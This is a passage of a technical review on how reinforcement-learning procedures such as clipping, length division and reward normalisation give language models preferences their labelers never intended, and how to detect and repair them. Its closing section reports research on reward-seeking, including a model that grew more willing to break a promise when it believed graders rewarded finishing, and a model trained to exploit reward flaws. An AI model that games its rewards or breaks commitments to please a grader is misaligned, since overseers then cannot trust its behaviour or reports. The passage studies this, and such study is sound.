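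A gain that filler text can nearly match is poor evidence of new mathematical ability. But the model's behaviour did change, and a low starting score does not explain why random rewards so often change it in a useful direction.

Chen and colleagues object that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. With clipping on, random rewards improved a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs but not Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may well have been trained on the test questions. This suggests that memorisation is not enough to produce a gain. The result is weaker evidence that a gain can occur without memorisation because, as they note, DeepSeek-R1 and the base Llama model both show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

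### The starting model and the prompt

Newer experiments provide better evidence that memorised test questions are not necessary. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated word problems in the style of grade-school arithmetic. The experiments used saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers published copies from many points in its training.

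One experiment compared the model at the end of its general pretraining with a version trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text. The researchers collected answers from each version, assigned them random rewards, and trained both versions on the same answers and rewards. The table shows accuracy over 16 runs of each combination.

| Answers written by | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
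|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data. Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot account for this difference, because the same wrong answers were rewarded by coin flip in both cases. Something about the starting model besides the quality of its answers must matter.

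In the second row, one run accounts for nearly all of the average gain. The run that reached 80 per cent gained 66.5 of the 72 points that the sixteen runs gained in total, and the other fifteen gained about 0.4 points each on average. The average gain in the last row is more convincing, because it would still be almost 12 points without the best run.

Mao and colleagues then took a version of the model from later in the same training stage, which scored 20.5 per cent, and replaced every training question with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5 per cent. When the whole prompt was random tokens, scores stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. Neither prompt contained a real problem, so the instruction must have made the difference. It presumably led the model to write something like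 a worked solution, and the random updates could then strengthen that behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

The two comparisons show that the procedure alone cannot determine the outcome. Neither changes the clipping rule, so the effect of clipping can't be inferred from them.

### Random rewards as a probe

Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to measure what a model could easily learn to do. The usual way to look for hidden abilities is to train a small classifier on a model's internal activity, but the classifier is given the right answers and may learn the task from them. Random rewards avoid this problem because they don't depend on the right answers. They prove that if nothing in training depends on a checker, replacing the checker with any other would not change the distribution of training runs. Any improvement must then draw on what the model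 already has and what the prompt provides.

Tested across OLMo-2's development, the probe suggested three stages:

| Point in training | Accuracy before | Average gain, true rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | – | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into the next stage | 13.5% | – | 26.8 |

Early in pretraining, the model learned almost nothing from either true or random rewards. By the end of pretraining it learned quickly from true rewards, and soon afterwards random rewards could help too. The evidence for this last stage is the weakest, because four of its eight runs reached 59 to 77.5 per cent and produced most of the average gain. Across the twelve versions tested from that period, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained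 more than 10 points.

Reporting the best of many random runs, chosen by test score, also uses the correct answers, even if the training did not. The best of 32 runs will look better than the best of eight by luck alone. The average is a safer measure, and Mao and colleagues use it in their formal definition.

### What becomes stronger

Across these experiments, random rewards could amplify existing habits, and whether this improved accuracy depended on the habit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate when it wrote code, so its scores rose as it wrote more code. OLMo2-7B-SFT already used code in 98 per cent of its answers, but got only 21 per cent of those right, compared with 40 per cent of the rest, so strengthening the habit would lower its accuracy. The Llama models in Shao and colleagues' study hardly used code, so they had no such habit to amplify.

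Informative rewards can reverse the pattern. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on true rewards, its use of code rose sharply at first, then declined as its reasoning in ordinary language improved. A bias towards existing habits may still matter in normal training, particularly when the reward carries little information. *DAPO* had reported that clipping reduces exploration with true rewards as well.

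Habits other than writing code are also involved. Shao and colleagues trained the model with a reward for any answer that did not repeat itself excessively, and its mathematics scores rose again. When they withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding the requested format no longer helped, but rewarding common wrong answers still raised MATH-500 scores about as much as before.

Random rewards do not reliably produce gains elsewhere. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a theory in which the speed of learning is proportional to one minus the sum of the checker's two error rates. A coin toss makes each error half the time, so the predicted speed is zero. Consistent with this prediction, Rad and colleagues, in experiments on code, and Lv and colleagues, in experiments on mathematics, found no learning when the reward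 became uninformative.

Gupta and Joshi regard the cause of the gains in Qwen as an open question. The best-supported effect of clipping is that it makes a model more deterministic under random rewards, which two groups observed when they switched clipping on and off. Its effect on accuracy is much less certain, because the groups got conflicting results. A better test would compare many runs with and without clipping, all with the same number of updates. It would score the models on new questions and use a good prompt to measure their starting scores.

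## Telling procedure-induced preferences from intended ones

When a model hedges, rambles or sounds too sure of itself, a developer needs to know whether the labelers wanted that. If they did, changing the training code removes something they asked for, but if they didn't, collecting more of the same labels is unlikely to help. The table compares the eight cases.

| Procedure | Preference it can produce | Goal or estimate changed | Evidence | Repair |
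|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score fitted to divided labelers | Answers that few people dislike, such as hedged ones | Goal: Borda count replaces majority preference | Proof for reward models, no test on chatbots | Predict vote shares, then choose a voting rule |
| Learning only from what was tried or kept | Safe options, easy problems | Estimate for neglected options, goal for discarded answers | Proof for simple learners, clear tests on weaker language models | Exploration bonus, more attempts at hard problems |
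| Step scores from sampled continuations | Tolerance of repairable errors, avoidance of sound steps on hard problems | Goal: chance of success replaces correctness | Strong for reward models, little for policies | Keep labels that a judge confirms, or reward changes in the chance of success |
| Discounts and length limits | Early stopping, shorter or longer answers | Goal for γ and limits, estimate for λ | Strong for the effects, disputed for the mechanisms | γ of 1, a better value function, a higher limit |
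| Value given to endings and interruptions | Lingering or quitting, avoiding or ignoring interruption | Goal | Strong in small simulated tasks | A learned value for the end, or episodes of fixed length |
| Loss averaged over each answer's tokens | Short right answers, long wrong ones | Estimate | Exact derivation and several controlled runs | A constant divisor |
| Rewards divided by their spread | Overconfident forecasts, extra weight on very easy and very hard questions | Goal, though some class it as a biased estimate | Very strong for forecasts, weak for mathematics scores | No division, or one divisor per batch |
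| Clipping, tested with random rewards | More of a model's usual outputs | Estimate | Agreement on certainty, conflict on accuracy | None agreed, since clipping also keeps training stable |

The third column shows whether a procedure misestimates the intended goal or replaces it. An estimate has a correct value, whereas someone has to choose a goal. A few entries are debatable. For example, dividing by answer length could also count as changing the goal.

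### Working out the update on paper

A developer can find a procedure-induced preference without a training run by writing down the average update that the code produces and comparing it with the gradient of the intended goal. Any difference in direction comes from the procedure. For a question with three or four possible answers, the developer can calculate this average exactly, and the result can reveal a wrong sign. Researchers used this method to find that neither of GRPO's divisions belongs in the gradient of the expected reward.

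The derivation gives the direction of a push but not how far the model will move. A neural network uses the same parameters for every answer, so a push on one answer also moves others, and thousands of small pushes may add up or cancel. The average also leaves out the effects of noise. In the two-option experiment with a baseline of −1, every update was right on average, yet some runs still settled on the worse option. Finally, the comparison assumes that somebody has already chosen the goal, because a derivation can show that a procedure maximises log p instead of p, but not which of them the designers should want.

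### Training twice

An ablation with the judgements held fixed measures how much the behaviour changes, which the derivation can't do. This is the counterfactual test in practice. Its main weakness is that changing one line of code often has more than one effect. For example, removing GRPO's division by the spread also makes the update for a question with one right answer in sixteen about a quarter as large relative to the KL penalty. A developer who leaves the other settings alone can't tell whether a difference comes from the new balance between questions or from the smaller updates. Tuning both versions separately, or matching the average size of their updates, would remove most of this doubt.

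Chance is the other problem. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of s, and the true difference between two procedures is δ, the usual formula for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level requires roughly

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs of each procedure. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a 4-point difference takes about four runs of each and a 2-point difference about sixteen. Many of the language-model studies used five or fewer, which is enough for a large calibration error but not for a one-point gain on a benchmark.

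An effect that grows steadily across several values of a setting is less likely to be due to chance. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used three strengths of length penalty, with four runs at each, and found that answers became shorter as the penalty grew. This kind of pattern doesn't show how the setting changes the behaviour. A setting can also have an effect without producing the pattern, because some effects level off early, as the effect of masking unfinished answers did in the study of coding models.

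### Known preferences and empty rewards

With real labelers, nobody knows exactly what the right result would have been. In a simulation, researchers know because they wrote the preferences themselves. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes it hot, and recorded their choices between cups at random temperatures without noting who made each choice. A model fitted to the pooled choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither person likes.

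A repeat of the test used a language model and two simulated labelers, one who preferred short sentences and one who preferred long ones. The model trained on both labelers' choices wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either labeler's own model did. As a control, another model was trained on the choices of a single simulated labeler who liked short and long sentences but not medium ones. It correctly produced both lengths and avoided the middle. The compromise therefore came from treating two people as one, not from difficulty in learning a preference with two separate peaks.

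The simulation shows what the procedure does to labelers of a certain kind, but not whether real labelers are of that kind or whether a repair will scale. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who made each choice, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

Replacing the reward with one that carries no information, such as a coin toss, removes the intended preferences altogether, but this test misses some of the best-documented procedure-induced preferences. Under a coin toss, long and short answers both have an average advantage of zero, so dividing the advantage by length changes nothing on average. The same holds for dividing it by the spread of the rewards. Both divisions distort a real signal, which a coin toss doesn't provide, so a developer who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that neither induces a preference.

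Training with constant rewards can reveal other effects, such as PPO making answers longer on problems the model never solved. Neither kind of uninformative reward can separate the procedure's effects from those of the starting model, so the test needs to be run on several models.

### Editing one feature of an answer

The methods so far start from the procedure. A developer can also start from a suspected preference and ask whether people share it.

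A simple version uses existing answers. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo mark the features present in 160,800 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. The dataset was meant to teach helpfulness and harmlessness, so they called these "target" features. They called 17 others, such as eloquence and positive tone, "spoiler" features. They then estimated how many points each feature added to a reward model's score with the others held constant. Before training on the dataset, the reward model gave harmless text 0.85 points less than harmful text, and afterwards it gave harmless text 2.09 points more. The bonus for eloquence remained, though it fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points.

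After training, the reward model still disagreed with the human label in 26 per cent of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label on only 34 per cent of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both before and after training, compared with 86 per cent of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both times. Many of the disagreements may therefore be mistakes or close calls in the labels, so the 26 per cent figure doesn't measure a fault in the procedure.

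Features also tend to occur together in real text, so a regression can attribute to eloquence the effect of another feature that appears with it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, avoided much of this problem by editing answers. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature, so that both versions had been through a rewrite. The five features were length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

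On average, having more of a feature correlated +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. That compares only the sizes of the correlations and understates the conflict, since people on average slightly preferred less of a feature. The reward models and the language models used as judges together disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. The reward models disagreed with it on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15 per cent for lists, which people liked too.

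Some of the apparent exaggeration arises because the study records which version a reward model scores higher, but not by how much. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one answer had it. If that preference were the same for every question, a reward model that learned it exactly would score the jargon version slightly higher every time, and the study would report a 100 per cent preference. Comparing predicted probabilities with vote shares would avoid this problem. The opposite signs of the two correlations are harder to explain by the counting method.

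An edit meant to change one feature of a text can also change others. In one of the paper's illustrations, the padded version of a sentence about exercise adds that the activity should last at least 30 minutes a day and names the hormone involved in stress. A judge who prefers the padded version may want the added information rather than the length.

Even a perfect edit reveals a mismatch but not its cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the biases partly to imbalances in the training labels, such as people's 65.5 per cent preference for structured answers, so the estimation procedure need not be responsible. To test the procedure, a developer could train two reward models on the same labels with different losses and compare their preferences on the same edited pairs. Any difference would come from the procedure.

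### Correcting the estimate

When a derivation shows that an estimate is biased, the obvious fix is to replace it with an unbiased one, as Dr. GRPO does by dividing by a constant. This removes the push from the bias whatever the labelers prefer, so nobody has to decide which behaviour is right. The unbiased estimate is usually noisier, and removing the bias can still leave a preference in behaviour, as in the two-lever example.

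Reweighting corrects for selection by weighting each kept sample by one over its probability of being kept. If the model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time and gets eight attempts, it produces at least one correct answer in about 34 per cent of batches, so the problem should count about three times when it does appear. This requires a good estimate of the probability. Small probabilities produce large weights and noisy updates, and no weight can restore a problem that never appears. The developer also has to decide what the weighted data should represent, which again means choosing between p and log p.

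An explicit model of the labelers' or checker's errors needs more assumptions. El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, suppose that a reward model accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻. They replace the observed reward r̃ with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^{+}}{1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}}$$

Suppose 10 per cent of wrong answers are marked right and 20 per cent of right answers are marked wrong. Correcting for these errors changes a reward of 1 to 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14. On average, a right answer then gets 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1, and a wrong answer gets 0.

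El Mansouri and colleagues point out that this correction does nothing in standard GRPO. It only shifts and stretches the rewards, and GRPO undoes both when it subtracts the mean and divides by the spread. They therefore replace the divisor with an estimate of the spread that error-free rewards would have had. In a test with Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, accuracy was 78.4 per cent with perfect rewards. With noisy rewards, it was 75.7 per cent without correction, 75.4 with the reward correction alone and 77.9 with the new divisor as well. Since the correction alone can't affect training, the 0.3-point difference between 75.7 and 75.4 gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance.

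Most of their results use Dr. GRPO, where the correction does have an effect. Subtracting the group average cancels the shift, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1.43 in the example above. This is equivalent to taking larger steps with a weaker KL penalty. Noise shrinks the signal relative to the penalty, so restoring the balance is reasonable, but a run with uncorrected rewards and a suitably weaker penalty should do equally well. With these error rates, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8 to 71.0 per cent on GSM8K, above the 65.7 it reached with perfect rewards. Removing bias can't explain a higher score than perfect rewards gave, so something else, such as the larger steps, probably contributed.

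The correction also uses one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, which El Mansouri and colleagues estimate from questions with known answers. It therefore can't remove a preference for a feature, such as length, that the noise model leaves out. If a reward model wrongly accepts long answers more often than short ones, long wrong answers still score higher on average than short wrong ones after the correction.

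### Training labelers to fit the formula

Changing the other side can also reduce the mismatch between labelers and formula. When people compare clips of an agent's behaviour, the standard formula assumes that they add up the reward in each clip. They may instead judge how good the decisions were, which can lead to a different preference. For example, a clip of someone winning the lottery has a higher total reward than a clip of someone losing, but buying the ticket was a poor decision in both.

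In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (latest version April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to follow the preference rule that the algorithm assumes. Participants learned the scoring of a simple delivery game and then compared pairs of routes. Showing them each route's total score, or how far it fell short of the best possible play, moved their choices strongly towards the assumed rule. The experiment had about 40 people per group. This method isn't practical, because real developers don't know the true scores.

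The practical versions had nine or ten people per group and gave mixed results. Teaching people to calculate either totals or shortfalls changed their choices as intended in the same game. But choices from the group trained on totals produced worse reward functions than the control group's, even though those choices fitted the assumed formula better. In a new game, only the training on totals still changed choices. The shortfall group reported more trouble concentrating. Changing only the question, to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", had a small effect in the expected direction. In a game with an element of chance, another question meant to steer people towards one rule moved them significantly towards a different one.

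Unlike the other repairs, this one changes the judgements. That was harmless in the experiments because the researchers had taught everyone what the routes were worth and could check the result. Developers have no such check with ordinary labelers, and could train them to express something other than what they care about. This repair also matters less for chatbots at present, because the assumed rules mostly coincide when people judge a single answer.

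### When a repair moves the bias

Removing one preference can strengthen another. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, a small Llama model learned from a reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens. Raising λ from 0 to 8 had these effects:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
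| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

In the third row, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the repair worked.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and describe it as pressure moving from length to confidence. The data fit a simpler account equally well, in which the length penalty directly discourages hedging because hedging takes words. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, which suggests that the reward model was not strongly rewarding confidence to begin with. The penalty caused the harm under either account, but training with the length penalty and no reward model would help to separate them.

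They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can rule out such a shift. As a simplified example, suppose a reward model gives 1 point for length and 1 point for confidence, a developer repairs it by removing the point for length, and training uses a KL penalty of weight 0.5. One starting model writes equal numbers of long hedged answers and short confident ones. Before the repair, both kinds earn 1 point, so training leaves them equally common. After the repair, only the confident answers earn a point, and training raises their share to 88 per cent. Another starting model writes only long answers, half of them confident. Its confident answers earn 1 point more than the others both before and after the repair, so training raises their share to 88 per cent either way. The repaired reward model is the same in both cases, and so is its score on any fixed test set, even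 though the repair changed the result of training only in the first case.

Published repairs can fail in this way. One method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length, measured over all prompts together, from 0.316 to 0.037. But Lamparth and colleagues found that, among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest of five reward models now preferred shorter answers, and in three of those four the new bias was larger than the original one. They also surveyed 30 studies of such repairs, and none reported enough to show that a repair had removed a bias without introducing another.

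They recommend optimising against the repaired reward, preferably from two different starting models, and measuring at least length, confidence and agreement with the user in the results. This can detect only the features measured. Bharadwaj and colleagues' repair is a milder example of the same problem. They trained reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had an exaggerated feature. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent overall, but rose from 12.6 to 17.3 for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 for agreement with the user, because the reward models now penalised both too heavily.

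Changes to the estimation procedure can also create preferences that nobody intended. Taking equal numbers of correct answers from easy and hard problems increases the share of lucky guesses, and masking unfinished answers to protect sound reasoning can make a model ramble. A developer who measures only the behaviour that prompted the change will miss these effects.

### What behaviour leaves open

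All of these methods compare a model with some statement of what people wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that we can't infer what people want from their behaviour without further assumptions. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward R, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. Many pairs of reward and planner produce exactly the same behaviour. The agent may be perfectly rational and want exactly what it does, it may want nothing and act from fixed habit, or it may want the opposite and always choose the worst actions for getting it.

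More observations don't help, because all these pairs predict the same actions. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Any of these odd pairs can be written by adding a few lines to a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of someone with ordinary wants and mistakes is probably longer.

An estimation procedure is easier to inspect than a human mind because its code is available. If a chatbot hedges, its labelers may have liked hedging, or they may have mostly wanted direct answers while the chatbot was trained with a loss that follows the Borda count. We can distinguish these explanations by checking the recorded votes and the code, but not from the chatbot's behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem still applies when we try to infer what the labelers wanted from their votes. A labeler may have picked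 a hedged answer because it was cautious, because it had fewer errors, or because the instructions said to.

The designers' intentions can also change over time. *DAPO* first removed an accidental penalty on long answers and later added a deliberate one. A developer may also discover that GRPO gives extra weight to hard questions and decide to keep that weighting.

Such a decision doesn't change the result of the counterfactual test. The tendency still depends on the procedure, but it is now also intended, like the discount that developers chose to shorten answers. It matters whether the designers knew what they were accepting, because keeping a procedure that raised a benchmark score doesn't mean approving of everything else it does. A list of intended behaviours, written before training, would at least show which preferences came first and which the designers adopted later.

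### A tendency or a value

A model that gives short answers in training may have learned a habit of brevity or a goal that short answers serve. The two may lead to different behaviour in new settings.

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues against assuming that a trained system pursues its reward. In policy gradient methods, reward is a number that strengthens some of the computations behind an action. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the computations for recognising rubbish, picking it up and throwing it away. If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, it has no particular reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek it. Selection for high reward doesn't show that the system pursues reward, since it selects equally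 for everything that accompanied the reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

The argument fits procedure-induced preferences closely. The coefficient in the update, rather than the checker's verdict, is the training signal that strengthens a computation. If the procedure penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones, the model can become wordier without representing length as a goal.

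A reply in the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* accepts that this can happen but denies that it is the rule. It describes two networks that choose between two levers, where only the left lever gives reward. A network with no memory, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull left and keeps pulling left even if the reward moves to the right lever. The other network has memory, receives its past rewards as input, and trains on many such swaps. After a swap, it fails a few times and then changes levers, with no further training. The same policy gradient method produced a habit in the first network and behavior that tracks reward in the second.

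The two positions are compatible if Turner claims only that reward does not automatically become the goal. Whether it does then depends on the network's inputs and how varied its training is. Turner's robot also starts with no knowledge of reward, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledges that starting from a pretrained language model could make a difference, but does not analyse that case.

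Newer evidence supports the reply for some models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader and tested whether its behaviour changed too. They trained one copy on invented documents in which graders reward a compact style of Python loop and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the ordinary style. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. If the first copy uses the compact style in 80 per cent of programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. If the model used the compact style purely from habit, the gap would be zero however strong the habit, because both copies would share it.

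In saved versions of an OpenAI o3 model from a training run without safety training, the gap grew as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. By late in training, the model was also much more willing to break a promise in order to finish a task when it believed that graders rewarded finishing. A check on the method used a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. That model had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

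This measures how sensitive a model is to beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both a model that pursues the grader's approval as a final goal and one that pursues it as a means to another goal, so even a large gap doesn't show what the final goal is. They tested coding style and honesty, but the same design would suit the preferences in the table. A developer could teach one copy of a model that graders reward long answers and another that they reward short ones. If dividing by length had left only a habit, both copies should keep writing long wrong answers. If both changed their answer length to match what they were taught, the model would be acting on its beliefs about the grader, and correcting the divisor might not be enough to change its behaviour.
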